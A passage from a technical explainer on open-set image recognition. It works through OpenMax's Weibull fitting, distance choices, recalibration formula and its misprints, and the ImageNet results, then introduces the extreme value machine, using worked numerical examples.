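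Bendale and Boult calibrate each class on examples for which it had the highest logit, because at test time they mainly want to check the class with the highest logit. They reuse the same fit when a class ranks second or third, and mention separate fits for each rank as a possible extension.

Leaving out the network's errors probably also makes the tail shorter, since misclassified images tend to have unusual vectors. Known images that the network misclassifies are then more likely to look like outliers. Bendale and Boult observed this, especially for images with several objects. One of their images is labeled "agama", a kind of lizard, but also shows a jeep. Its logits were too far from the agama MAV, and the most probable class was "jeep", at only 0.26. Rejecting such an image lowers the measured accuracy on known classes only if the network had classified it correctly.

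Using a single mean per class is a simplification. Bendale and Boult took the idea from nearest-class-mean classifiers, and they acknowledge that a model with several centres per class could be more accurate. They defend the single mean on the grounds that a network that recognizes an object from any angle should produce similar logits for all its views. For example, a shark with open jaws doesn't look much like a shark from the side, but both images should raise the logits for other shark classes.

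Context can make a single mean a poor summary of a class. "Towards Open Set Deep Networks" acknowledges that a baseball on a desk may activate different related classes from one in a pitcher's hand. Suppose the logits for "baseball" and "baseball player" are near (12, 2) for balls on desks and near (12, 10) for balls in play. With equal numbers of each, the mean activation vector (MAV) is (12, 6), which is 4 away from both groups. An unknown object with logits of (12, 6) would have a distance of zero and match the baseball class perfectly, although no baseball in the training set has logits like that.

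Fitting each class separately accounts for differences in spread between classes. In an earlier open-set method, Bendale and Boult used one distance threshold for every class, which worked because they had first learned a transformation of the features that made the classes comparable. Logits are not transformed in this way. Suppose two classes both have κ = 1.5. If the first has τ = 10 and λ = 2, F reaches 0.95 at a distance of about 14.2. If the second is tighter, with τ = 4 and λ = 1, F reaches 0.95 at about 6.1. A distance of 10 is then unremarkable for the first class but extreme for the second. The drawback of separate fits is that each one uses only η distances, and η was 20 in these experiments.

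### Euclidean, cosine and combined distance

The Euclidean distance between an input's logits v and the MAV μ is √Σ(v_i − μ_i)². The cosine distance, 1 − v·μ/(‖v‖‖μ‖), depends only on the angle between the two vectors. Bendale and Boult used a weighted combination of cosine distance and normalized Euclidean distance in their main experiments.

Suppose the MAV for "cat" is (10, 4, 1), with the logits in the order cat, dog, horse. The last column below is the cosine distance plus one twentieth of the Euclidean distance, a weight chosen only for this example.

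| Input | Logits | Euclidean | Cosine | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical cat | 11, 5, 1 | 1.4 | 0.001 | 0.07 |
| MAV at half strength | 5, 2, 0.5 | 5.4 | 0 | 0.27 |
| MAV at four times its strength | 40, 16, 4 | 32.4 | 0 | 1.62 |
| Fooling image | 10, −5, −8 | 12.7 | 0.52 | 1.15 |

By all three distances, the fooling image is much further from the MAV than the typical cat is, although its cat logit equals the average. But the cosine distance between the MAV and any positive multiple of it is zero, so a limit on cosine distance accepts everything inside an unbounded cone. Bendale and Boult acknowledge in their supplement that cosine distance may fail to restrict the accepted region for points that are at a small angle from the MAV but "still far away in terms of Euclidean distance".

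A limit on Euclidean distance from the class mean accepts only the points inside a ball, which is a bounded region. Adding cosine distance keeps the region bounded, because the Euclidean part alone exceeds any threshold far enough from the mean. The Euclidean part needs scaling down before the two are added, because distances between logits can run into the tens, whereas cosine distance never exceeds 2. Without scaling, the sum would depend almost entirely on Euclidean distance.

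This guarantee applies to logits, not to images. Many different images can produce nearly the same logits, and OpenMax will accept an image of an unknown object as a known class if its logits fall near the MAV under any of these distances.

The choice of distance made little difference in the experiments. The combined distance had the best F-measure, with cosine and Euclidean distance marginally behind, and OpenMax beat thresholded softmax probabilities with all three. Bendale and Boult used a tail size of η = 20 for every distance, so the gap could shrink if another tail size suits the cosine or Euclidean version better. The better argument against using cosine distance alone is that the region it accepts is an unbounded cone.

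### What libMR does to the distances before fitting

Bendale and Boult fit the distribution with FitHigh, the function libMR provides for data where larger is better. FitHigh is the right function because OpenMax has to model the largest distances, but its name can mislead newcomers, since smaller distances are better. Its counterpart, FitLow, would fit the examples closest to the mean.

libMR handles both shifts and sign changes, but only the shift matters here because the distance keeps its sign in the OpenMax formula. τ is the amount subtracted from every distance, and λ and κ describe the shifted distances. The fitted object stores the transformation so that it can apply it to new distances.

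An ordinary two-parameter Weibull fit has no such step and estimates λ and κ from the raw distances, which amounts to setting τ = 0. MATLAB's wblfit does this, and Bendale and Boult warn in the notes to their code that libMR gives "slightly different" results.

τ can be estimated along with the other two parameters, but MathWorks, in *three parameter weibull distribution*, warns that the likelihood can become infinite. If κ is below 1, the density rises without limit near τ, so the likelihood also grows without limit as τ approaches the smallest observation. Fixing τ before fitting the other parameters avoids this problem, and a simple rule is to place it a set amount below the smallest distance in the tail.

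The OpenMax paper doesn't give the rule that FitHigh follows, so the table shows how much the shift matters for a tail of eight distances: 10.2, 10.5, 10.8, 11.2, 11.7, 12.3, 13.2 and 15.0. It gives the maximum likelihood fit with no shift, with a shift that reduces the smallest distance to 1, and with one that reduces it to 0.1.

| Shift τ | κ | λ | F(9) | F(11) | F(14) | F(16) | 1 − F(18) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
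| 0 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.998 | 0.0000001 |
| 9.2 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.91 | 0.991 | 0.0005 |
| 10.1 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.974 | 0.007 |

The three curves have very different parameters but nearly agree across the range of the data, and they diverge only beyond it. The chance of a distance above 18 is about one in eight million with no shift and about one in 150 with the largest shift.

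This difference has little effect on OpenMax, which uses F to adjust the logits, because 0.993 has almost the same effect as 0.9999999. It would matter a great deal for a method that sets its threshold very close to 1, as the biometric test did. The unshifted fit also gives a small positive F to an input at distance 9, which is closer to the MAV than every example in the tail. A developer can find out which shift a library has used by evaluating F at smaller and smaller distances until it reaches zero.

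### What the fitted value means

For the earlier class with τ = 10, λ = 2 and κ = 1.5, an input at distance 11 is half a scale unit above the shift, so F = 1 − exp(−0.5^1.5) = 0.30. F rises to 0.84 at distance 13 and 0.99 at distance 16.

An F of 0.30 doesn't mean that the input is closer to the MAV than most members of the class. The fit describes only the η most distant examples, so F places an input among examples that are already unusual. If the class has n training examples, the share of them that lie closer to the MAV than the input is roughly

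1 − (η/n)(1 − F)

With n = 1,000 and η = 20, the three inputs compare with the whole class as follows.

| Distance | F | Approximate share of the class closer to the MAV |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.30 | 98.6% |
| 13 | 0.84 | 99.7% |
| 16 | 0.99 | 99.99% |

So even the input with the lowest F is farther from the class mean than about 986 of the 1,000 training examples. Most known inputs get an F of zero or close to it if their distances are similar to those of the training examples. F also depends on η, because the same distance ranks differently in a longer tail.

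Bendale and Boult call F the estimated probability that the input is an outlier with respect to the class. Converting this to the probability that the input belongs to an unknown class would require knowing how often unknown inputs occur and how far from the MAV they fall, and the fit contains no information about either.

Suppose the class is "dog". The formula above implies that about 0.3% of real dogs lie at a distance of 13 or more. The last column of the next table applies Bayes' rule to inputs that the network labels "dog" and that lie at a distance of 13 or more.

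| Share of "dog" answers that come from unknown classes | Share of those unknown inputs at 13 or beyond | Chance that an input at 13 or beyond is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 30% | 9% |
| 10% | 1% (wolves, perhaps) | 26% |

F(13) is 0.84 in every row. Bendale and Boult consider rejecting inputs with a simple threshold on F, but they write that it is hard to calibrate because it depends on the unknown classes. They choose a continuous adjustment of the logits instead.

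As with the PI-SVM, setting a threshold on F for a single class is equivalent to setting one on the distance itself. But the Weibull also gives estimates for inputs beyond the largest training distance, all of which simple ranking would treat alike.

### Later versions of the fit

Results published under the name "OpenMax" don't all come from the same fit, partly because they use different layers. Bendale and Boult call the logits the "penultimate" layer because softmax comes after them, but other researchers often use that word for the layer before the logits. Van den Bergh and colleagues' comparison of open-set methods lists the deep features as OpenMax's input. The open-source pytorch-ood implementation (*Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.openmax.torch*) uses the logits, as the original does.

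The logits are z = Wφ + b, so the MAV is Wφ̄ + b, where φ̄ is the average deep feature vector of the same examples. The constant b cancels when we subtract the MAV from an input's logits, which makes the Euclidean distance between them ‖W(φ − φ̄)‖. With 512 deep features and 10 classes, W maps 512 dimensions to 10, so φ can move in at least 502 independent directions without changing the logits. If an unknown object differs from a known class only in those directions, a fit to the logits can't detect it, but a fit to the deep features might. Those directions may also carry variation unrelated to class, such as lighting, which would add noise to the deep-feature distances, so experiments are needed to determine which layer works better.

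The distance measure also varies. Van den Bergh and colleagues class OpenMax among the methods that ignore the magnitude of the features. That description fits a cosine distance but not the Euclidean or combined distance, both of which change when the vector gets longer. In pytorch-ood, the weight of the Euclidean distance is 1.0 by default, but the library's usage example sets it to 0.5. The default tail size in pytorch-ood is 25 instead of 20.

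A developer can also multiply the training distances by a constant before fitting, which makes the method more tolerant if the constant is above 1 and less tolerant if it is below 1. With a multiplier of 1.5 and a shift that scales with the data, the example class would have τ = 15 and λ = 3. An input at distance 13 would then get an F of 0 instead of 0.84. The constant has to apply only to the training distances, because multiplying the new distances as well would cancel the effect.

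Even with the same layer and distance, the fitted parameters can depend on the software. The Vision and Security Technology Lab at Colorado Springs, where Bendale and Boult developed OpenMax, later released VAST, a package that includes OpenMax and the extreme value machine. According to its description on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, VAST replaces libMR with a version that can run on graphics processors, which is considerably faster but may give slightly different Weibull parameters. A comment in one version of the pytorch-ood code refers to "the broken libmr", so some developers may have to switch. They can fit the same distances with both libraries and compare F at a few points. This is more informative than comparing κ and λ, since very different parameters can describe almost the same curve.

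## Computing an unknown-class probability with OpenMax

Each known class now has a fitted function F that converts an input's distance from the class's mean activation vector (MAV) into a number between 0 and 1. The second half of OpenMax removes part of each leading logit, more when F is higher, and assigns the total removed to an extra class called "unknown". Softmax then runs over the known classes and the unknown class, so the probabilities of the known classes no longer have to add up to one.

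### The recalibration, step by step

Number the classes by rank for the input in question, so that v₁ is the highest logit, v₂ the next, and so on. Bendale and Boult then do the following:

1. For each of the α highest-ranked classes, measure the distance from the input's logits to that class's MAV and compute F_i.
2. Set ω_i = 1 − r_i·F_i, where r_i is a weight that falls with rank. All other classes get ω_i = 1.
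3. Multiply each logit by its ω_i to get the revised logits.
4. Add up the removed amounts, Σ v_i(1 − ω_i), to get the logit of the unknown class.
5. Apply softmax to the revised logits and the unknown logit.
6. Reject the input if the unknown class has the highest probability, or if the highest probability is below a threshold ε.

Bendale and Boult used α = 10 with their 1,000 classes. They weight by rank because they expect the distance to be informative only for the few top-ranked classes.

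Suppose a network gives an image logits of 8 for cat, 4 for dog and 1 for horse, and the three values of F are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. With α = 3 and weights of 1, 2/3 and 1/3, the calculation goes like this:

| Class | Logit | F | Weight | Amount removed | Revised logit | Softmax | OpenMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 8 | 0.9 | 1 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 0.981 | 0.0003 |
| Dog | 4 | 0.6 | 2/3 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 0.018 | 0.001 |
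| Horse | 1 | 0.6 | 1/3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.0003 |
| Unknown | | | | | 9.0 | | 0.998 |

The plain network gives the cat class a probability of 98%, while OpenMax gives the unknown class 99.8%. OpenMax keeps the sum of the logits at 13, as Bendale and Boult intended, but the unknown class now combines contributions from three classes. Its logit of 9.0 is therefore higher than the cat's original 8.

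For an image of a fairly ordinary cat, F might be 0.1 for cat, 0.9 for dog and 0.95 for horse, since cats tend to lie far from the average dog or horse. The revised logits are then 7.2, 1.6 and 0.68, the unknown logit is 3.5, and the probability of cat is 0.97.

The revision can also change which known class ranks first. In the table, dog overtakes cat because the cat logit falls so much. The unknown class still has the highest probability there, but in other cases the change in ranking can alter the prediction. Bendale and Boult show a photograph of a police van that softmax labels correctly with a probability of 0.65. OpenMax labels it an ambulance, with a probability of 0.45. A developer who adds OpenMax to a finished classifier should therefore measure its accuracy on known classes again.

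### A misprinted formula and two sets of weights

Bendale and Boult write in their text that the method uses the Weibull distribution function, but their pseudocode has

ω_i = 1 − ((α − i)/α)·exp(−(‖x − τ_i‖/λ_i)^κ_i)

The exponential is 1 − F rather than F, so the formula as written removes the most from inputs close to the MAV and nothing from inputs far away, the opposite of what the method is meant to do. The preprint and the conference version both have this line.

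Working code uses F. The implementation that Hassen and Chan published in *OpenNet* calls the copy of libMR in Bendale and Boult's repository and subtracts the weighted F from 1. *Advanced Vision Transformers and Open-Set Learning for Robust Mosquito Classification* (2024) also takes 1 − F as the recalibrated score of a class. But the misprint also appears in *Classification-Reconstruction Learning for Open-Set Recognition* (Yoshihashi, Shao and colleagues, 2018), which writes "WeibullCDF" in its formula and then equates it with the exponential alone.

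The printed weight (α − i)/α is a separate problem. With ranks counted from 1 and α = 3, it gives 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The top class can then lose at most two thirds of its logit, and the third class loses nothing, although α is supposed to be the number of revised classes. Hassen and Chan use (α + 1 − i)/α, which gives 1, 2/3 and 1/3. The discrepancy may arise only because ranks were counted from 0, as in many programming languages, since the printed formula then gives the same weights as the code.

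The three versions give very different results for the same image:

| Version | Unknown logit | Probability of cat | Probability of unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| F, weights 1, 2/3, 1/3 | 9.0 | 0.0003 | 0.998 |
| F, weights 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 5.6 | 0.08 | 0.84 |
| 1 − F, weights 2/3, 1/3, 0 (as printed) | 1.1 | 0.98 | 0.002 |

With α = 10, the top weight is 1 or 0.9, so the choice matters less than it does for small α, where it can disable the method. If α = 1, the printed weight is zero and OpenMax revises nothing. If α = 2, the printed weights are 1/2 and 0. A positive top logit then keeps at least half of its value and the unknown class receives at most the other half, so the unknown class can tie with the top class but never score higher.

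With α = 1 and a weight of 1, the unknown logit is v₁F₁, the top class's logit becomes v₁(1 − F₁), and the runner-up's stays at v₂. If v₁ is positive, the unknown class has the highest logit when F₁ is above both 1/2 and v₂/v₁. The first condition requires the distance from the MAV to exceed the median of the fitted tail. The second makes rejection harder when the top two classes have similar logits.

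Sfeila (2024) gives apparent errors in the published algorithm as the reason for using a different rule in the Python package *MeROS*. The rule keeps the weights (α − i)/α but replaces F(d) with the difference between F at the input's distance and F at the mirror image of that distance across the median. An input whose distance is near the median loses almost none of its activation, while one unusually far from the class centre or close to it loses a lot. This makes sense if the Weibull describes all of a class's distances, because few examples may lie very close to the centre.

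The MeROS rule doesn't suit a Weibull fitted only to the largest distances. Take a class with τ = 10, λ = 2 and κ = 1.5, whose fitted median is 11.6. An input at distance 8 is closer to the MAV than anything in the tail and has F = 0. Its mirror image about the median is at 15.1, where F = 0.98, so the rule would treat a typical input as an outlier. Sfeila reports that the changes improved results on one audio recognition task.

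### How runners-up can outvote the right class

OpenMax adds a contribution from every revised class to the unknown logit, and most of those classes are wrong even when the input belongs to a known class. For example, a cat is usually an outlier among dogs and among horses. Its distances from their MAVs are weak evidence of whether it is a cat, but OpenMax uses them as evidence that it is unknown.

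This does little harm with three classes and one dominant logit, but it can do harm with α = 10. Suppose an image lies exactly at its class's MAV, so F₁ = 0, and has a top logit of 15. The next nine classes each have a logit of 8 and F = 1. Their weights run from 0.9 down to 0.1 and add up to 4.5, so the unknown logit is 4.5 × 8 = 36. The unknown-class probability is then almost exactly 1, and OpenMax rejects the image even though it belongs to a known class.

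The runner-up classes evidently don't always contribute much to the unknown logit. In one of Bendale and Boult's examples, a photograph of a baseball has a probability of 0.94 under both softmax and OpenMax, so the runners-up can't have contributed much. Their contribution in another network depends on the sizes of their logits and the widths of their tails. A developer can measure it by computing the unknown logit for held-out known inputs and separating the correct class's part from the other classes' part. If the other classes contribute most of it, a smaller α is the obvious thing to try.

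Another option is to reduce the contributions directly. *VAEMax* (2024), which adapts OpenMax to detect unfamiliar attacks in network traffic, does this by adding an "attenuation rate" to the recalibration formula.

The published algorithm leaves the logits of classes outside the top α unchanged, but Hassen and Chan's code sets them to zero. With 1,000 classes and the code's default of α = 4, 996 classes would have a logit of zero, and together they would add as much to the softmax denominator as a single class with a logit of ln 996, or about 6.9. The effect is negligible with ten classes.

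The same code exponentiates the revised logits directly and prints an error message if their sum is infinite. Overflow is more likely than with ordinary softmax because the unknown logit can be several times larger than any of the original logits. Subtracting the largest revised logit from all of them before exponentiating prevents overflow without changing the probabilities.

### Negative logits

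The formula treats a logit as an amount of evidence that can move from one class to another, which doesn't work for negative logits. Multiplying a logit of −3 by an ω of 1/3 is meant to reduce it, but raises it to −1 and adds −2 to the unknown class's logit. Since ω is between 0 and 1, a revised logit is negative exactly when the original was.

The next table compares two networks whose logits differ by a constant of 6. Ordinary softmax gives the top class a probability of 0.867 in both. The OpenMax calculation uses α = 3, weights of 1, 2/3 and 1/3, and the same value of F for all three classes.

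| Logits | F | Unknown logit | Probability of top class | Probability of unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.006 |
| 5, 3, 1 | 1 | 7.3 | 0.0007 | 0.996 |
| −1, −3, −5 | 0 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.70 |
| −1, −3, −5 | 1 | −4.7 | 0.71 | 0.007 |

With positive logits, OpenMax accepts the familiar input and rejects the distant one. With negative logits, it rejects the familiar input because the unknown class has a higher logit of zero, and accepts the distant input because the unknown logit has dropped to −4.7.

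Adding the same constant to every output bias doesn't change the usual softmax loss, so training with that loss doesn't determine which of the networks that differ only by this constant a developer gets. The constant also doesn't change the Euclidean distances from the MAVs, so the Weibull fits are identical and only the recalibration differs.

One remedy is to revise only the classes with positive logits. The unknown logit then stays at or above zero, but OpenMax would reject every input whose logits are all negative, including the familiar one above. Another remedy is to add a constant to all the biases so that the leading logits of known inputs are positive. A larger constant also increases the contributions from the runners-up, so the constant is effectively another setting to choose on held-out data. The problem should be rarer in networks with many classes, because the ten highest of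 1,000 logits are more likely to be positive than all of the logits in a small network.

### Two ways to reject

OpenMax rejects an input if the unknown class has the highest probability or if no class reaches the threshold ε. Bendale and Boult consider the threshold necessary because some images of unknown objects have logits close enough to a MAV to pass the first test, for example when the object is small or resembles a known class. These logits are low overall, so a low probability is the only sign that the object is unknown.

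Software doesn't always apply both criteria. pytorch-ood returns the unknown class's output as its outlier score. In *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024) instead score inputs by the probabilities of the known classes. They argue that the unknown probability adds no information, because a high value forces the known-class probabilities to be low, but a low value doesn't mean that any of them is high.

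Suppose the logits are 4, 3.9 and 3.8 and F is zero throughout. The unknown class then has a probability of 0.007, and the top class has a probability of only 0.36. A system that requires a top probability of at least ε = 0.5 rejects this input, while a system that uses only the unknown-class probability accepts it. Two AUROC values for the same fitted OpenMax can therefore differ solely because they were computed from different scores.

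The table compares softmax and OpenMax probabilities for a few images from the paper. For genuine examples, it lists the probability of the correct class, and for the other images, the probability of the class that the network confused them with.

| Image | Class | Softmax | OpenMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine baseball | Baseball | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Fooling image | Baseball | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Rocks | Baseball | 0.15 | 0.17 |
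| Genuine hammerhead | Hammerhead | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Fooling image | Hammerhead | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Another fish | Hammerhead | 0.25 | 0.10 |

OpenMax makes a large difference to the fooling images. The rocks and the fish already have low softmax probabilities, so a plain threshold could reject them too. Six hand-picked images don't prove much, but they suggest that OpenMax helps most with fooling images.

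Bendale and Boult also tried an adversarial image, a photograph of a hammerhead with tiny pixel changes that make the network label it "scuba diver". OpenMax rejected it as unknown, with a probability of 0.49. After they blurred the image slightly, OpenMax classified it as a hammerhead with a probability of 0.79. They left adversarial images out of their measured experiments because the results would depend on which pairs of classes they chose. For example, OpenMax would probably fail to reject a hammerhead image altered to be labeled "great white shark", since the two classes have similar logits.

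### The theorem about open-space risk

Open-space risk is the risk of giving a known label to an input that lies far from all the training data. Softmax does nothing to limit this risk, because increasing the top logit raises the top class's probability no matter how far the logits have moved from those of any training example.

Bendale and Boult's theorem states that a network with OpenMax limits open-space risk, with distance measured between logits. F increases with distance from a class's MAV, so an input is treated as less likely to belong to the class as it moves away. They take this as the basis for what earlier work calls a compact abating probability, a membership probability that decays with distance so that a threshold on it limits open-space risk. OpenMax applies a weighted monotonic transformation to F, and two theorems from their previous paper then imply that a threshold on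 the unknown probability limits the risk.

The proof has 1 − ω decreasing with distance, a slip that matches the misprint in the algorithm. When the formula contains F, 1 − ω equals r·F, which increases with distance, while ω, the share of the logit that the class keeps, decreases. Correcting this doesn't affect the idea of the proof.

The negative logits are a more serious problem, because they break the link between distance and the unknown probability. Take a cat class with a MAV of (10, 4, 1), and two inputs that are both so far from every class that F is 1 throughout:

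| Logits | Distance from the cat MAV | Unknown logit | Probability of cat | Probability of unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, −5, −8 | 12.7 | 4.0 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 10, −10, −20 | 25.2 | −3.3 | 0.93 | 0.03 |

The second input is twice as far away, and OpenMax accepts it as a cat. Lowering the dog and horse logits further brings the cat's probability closer to 1, so the accepted region is unbounded in that direction. The theorem therefore needs an extra condition, such as requiring the revised logits to stay positive. If they do, the weights start at 1, and α is at least 2, then the unknown logit far from all the MAVs approaches v₁ plus a share of the other leading logits, which is larger than any known class's remaining logit.

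This counterexample uses logit values that real images may never produce. But Bendale and Boult did observe low logits for the other classes in many fooling images, so a developer who revises every class of a small network should check whether it occurs.

Even where the theorem holds, it only rules out accepting inputs whose logits are arbitrarily far from every MAV. OpenMax can still accept an unknown object whose logits are near a MAV, because the definition of open space excludes such points. The bounded region in which inputs are accepted can also be large. If a class has a wide tail, its region may contain most of the unknown inputs that the system will ever see.

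Bisgin and colleagues argue that if known and unknown inputs overlap in a network's features, no method applied after training can separate them. Yoshihashi and colleagues attribute this overlap to training, which encourages the logits to identify the class but not to preserve other information about the image. They also train the network to reconstruct its input, and measure distance from the class mean using both the logits and the compressed representations used for reconstruction. Two images with the same logits can then have different distances from the class mean.

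OpenMax is less likely to accept an unknown input by accident because the input's whole pattern of logits must match a class's MAV. This requirement gives weaker protection against an attacker who knows the MAV and can adjust an image until its logits match it.

### The ImageNet experiment of 2016

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax with AlexNet on 80,000 images:

- 50,000 validation images from the 1,000 known classes of ImageNet 2012
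- 15,000 images from about 360 classes that were in ImageNet 2010 but not in the 2012 version
- 15,000 fooling images, 15 for each known class

"Towards Open Set Deep Networks" recalibrates each of an image's ten crops separately, averages the ten sets of 1,001 probabilities, and applies the threshold to the highest average. It chooses η, α and ε on separate data, using a grid search over training images and a sample of images from outside the known classes. Choosing the settings this way therefore requires some known unknown examples, even though the Weibull fits need only known classes.

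OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with its best threshold, and 9,847 more than the plain network. The paper reports these gains as 4.3% and 12.3%, which are percentages of all 80,000 images. The totals in the next table follow from these differences and AlexNet's accuracy of 57.1% on known images.

| System | Correct images (approximate) | Share of 80,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain AlexNet | 28,550 | 35.7% |
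| Softmax with the best threshold | 34,950 | 43.7% |
| OpenMax | 38,400 | 48.0% |
| Rejecting every image | 30,000 | 37.5% |

Rejecting every image gives higher accuracy than the plain network here because three in eight images are unknown or fooling images. So accuracy is a poor guide, and Bendale and Boult used an F-measure as their main score. They count correctly classified known images as true positives, misclassified known images as false positives, and unknown or fooling images that the system accepts as false negatives, though this last group would usually be called false positives.

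Swapping the names "false positive" and "false negative" doesn't change the F-measure, 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), because it treats both kinds of error alike. For the plain network, the F-measure is 57,100/(57,100 + 21,450 + 30,000), or about 0.53. A more important problem is that the definition doesn't make clear whether rejecting an image from a known class counts as a misclassification. If it doesn't count, rejecting a known image that the network would have misclassified improves the score.

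OpenMax reached an F-measure of 0.595, while the 1-vs-Set Machine, which uses linear SVMs, reached 0.407 on the same logits. The plain network scores about 0.53, so the 1-vs-Set Machine is a weak baseline and thresholded softmax is the more informative comparison.

The mixture of test images also favours OpenMax. Half of the images it should reject are fooling images, which Bendale and Boult say it rejects much better than real images of unknown classes. The extra 3,450 correct images equal 23% of the number of fooling images, so the fooling images could in principle account for the whole gain. Separate curves show OpenMax ahead of softmax on both kinds of image, but they compare the two methods at equal thresholds. Bendale and Boult point out that OpenMax rejects more inputs than softmax at any fixed threshold, so the curves don't show how much better it separates known from unknown objects.

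Some of the additional rejections are mistakes. OpenMax rejected a photograph of a gyromitra, a kind of mushroom, even though softmax gave the correct class a probability of 0.9991. How often this happens depends on the Weibull fit, which developers are still adjusting. *C$^2$T-OpenMax* (2026), a version for identifying WiFi devices by their radio signals, leaves correctly classified but low-confidence training examples out of the MAV and the Weibull fit. That probably shortens the tails, which would help OpenMax reject unknown devices but could also make it reject more known ones.

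OpenMax's clearest failures in 2016 involved classes that resemble each other. It mistook a subway train for a streetcar and raised the probability of that wrong label from 0.52 to 0.64. Bendale and Boult compared the MAVs of all 1,000 classes and found that most of OpenMax's misclassifications occurred between fine-grained categories, whose MAVs lie close together.

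## Modelling the margin around each training sample with the extreme value machine

OpenMax measures how far an input lies from the mean of a class and ignores how close the neighbouring classes are. The extreme value machine (EVM; Rudd, Jain and colleagues, 2015) instead fits Weibull distributions to the gaps between classes, with a separate fit for each training example.

Because each example has its own fit, a class can have any shape. In the earlier baseball example, an unknown object halfway between the balls on desks and the balls in play matched the class mean exactly. That object is 4 away from the nearest baseball, and the EVM rejects it if 4 is a long way in that part of the space.

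### From half-distances to a probability of inclusion

Take one training image of a cat, and suppose the nearest training image from any other class is a dog at distance 1.6. A boundary drawn midway between them would pass 0.8 from the cat, and this half-distance is the cat's margin. Another sample of dogs would have put the boundary somewhere else, so Rudd and colleagues treat the margin as a random quantity and estimate its distribution from several neighbours. For each training example x_i, the procedure is:

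1. Compute the distances from x_i to all training examples of other classes.
2. Keep the η smallest and halve them.
3. Fit a Weibull distribution with its shift fixed at zero, which gives a scale λ_i and a shape κ_i.

The probability that a query at distance d from x_i belongs with x_i is then

Ψ_i = exp(−(d/λ_i)^κ_i)

Ψ is 1 − F, the fitted probability that the margin is larger than d. A high Ψ is therefore evidence for accepting the query, whereas a high F in OpenMax is evidence for rejecting it. The fit uses half-distances, but d is the query's whole distance from x_i.

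Suppose η = 5 and the cat's nearest neighbours from other classes are at distances 1.6, 2.6, 3.6, 4.4 and 5.4. The margins are 0.8, 1.3, 1.8, 2.2 and 2.7, and maximum likelihood gives λ ≈ 2 and κ ≈ 3. Queries at different distances from the cat then get these values:

| Distance d | (d/2)³ | Ψ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 3.375 | 0.03 |

Rudd and colleagues designed Ψ to fall to zero around the margin, but it falls gradually. At 0.8, halfway to the nearest dog, Ψ is still 0.94, and at the dog's own position it is 0.60. They call this a soft margin. It keeps one mislabelled or unusual neighbour from determining the boundary, but the resulting region can cover examples of other classes. A query at the dog's position will still usually get the label "dog", because the dog's own Ψ is 1 at distance zero.

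Rudd and colleagues base the formula for Ψ on what they call the margin distribution theorem. The theorem states that the smallest margins of a positive example x_i follow a Weibull distribution if there are "sufficiently many" negative examples from well-defined class distributions and the margin distribution is continuous and non-degenerate. To prove it, they apply the limit theorem for maxima to the negated margins and infer the type of limit from the fact that these cannot exceed zero. That inference needs checking, as it did for the biometric scores.

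Even so, the EVM uses the Weibull for small distances, where it is a natural limit law, while OpenMax uses it for large ones. The two methods also need different data:

| | OpenMax | EVM |
|---|---|---|
| Reference point | Mean of the class | Each training example |
| Distances in the fit | To the class's own examples | To examples of other classes |
| End of the sample | Largest | Smallest |
| Number of fits | One per class | One per training example |

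*COSTARR* (2025) groups OpenMax and the extreme value machine (EVM) with the post-processors, methods that adapt a network to unknown classes after training. Both can run on stored deep features. But the EVM needs at least two known classes, because it measures the distance from each sample to negative examples from other classes.

### The decision rule

A class's score for a query is the highest Ψ among its training examples. The EVM outputs the class with the highest score if that score is at least θ, and "unknown" otherwise.

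The EVM can choose a different class from that of the nearest training example. Suppose a query lies 2 from the cat above and 1.5 from a dog that has closer neighbours in other classes, and the dog's parameters are λ = 1 and κ = 3. The cat's Ψ is 0.37 and the dog's is 0.03, so with θ = 0.3 the EVM labels the query a cat, although the dog is nearer. The class scores don't have to add up to one, and all of them can be near zero.

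For one training example, Ψ ≥ θ means

d ≤ λ(−ln θ)^(1/κ)

With λ = 2 and κ = 3, the accepted radius is 1.77 for θ = 0.5 and 2.77 for θ = 0.07. The accepted region of a class is the union of the balls of accepted radius around its training examples, so it is bounded under Euclidean distance. Under cosine distance, each ball becomes a cone that extends indefinitely, as with OpenMax.

Rudd and colleagues also tried averaging the k highest values of Ψ in each class instead of taking the highest one. Choosing k between 1 and 10 on validation data improved accuracy by only 1% to 2%. To choose θ, they recommend withholding some of the known classes in turn and treating them as unknown. Vignotto and Engelke object that known classes carry no information about unknown ones, and that Rudd and colleagues offer no way to set θ for a chosen rate of wrongly rejected known inputs. The second problem is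 easy to solve, because a developer can find that θ from the scores of held-out known inputs, as with any other score.

### Extreme vectors as a set-cover problem

Keeping every training example makes the model as large as the training set, and each query requires computing a distance to every example. Many of the fits are redundant because neighbouring examples of one class cover much the same region. Rudd and colleagues treat x_j as redundant if another example x_i of the same class gives it Ψ_i(x_j) ≥ ς, where ς is a coverage threshold. They then look for the smallest set of examples that covers the whole class and keep only those examples, which they call extreme vectors.

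This is the set-cover problem, for which no fast exact algorithm is known. The greedy approximation repeatedly picks the example that covers the most uncovered examples, until all are covered. For a class of N examples, it picks at most about 1 + ln N times the minimum number needed, which is about eight times the minimum for 1,300 images.

For example, suppose five cat samples lie on a line at positions 0, 1, 2, 3 and 6, each with λ = 2 and κ = 3. With ς = 0.5, each sample covers every point within a distance of 1.77.

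| Position | Covers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0, 1, 2 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 3 | 2, 3 |
| 6 | 6 |

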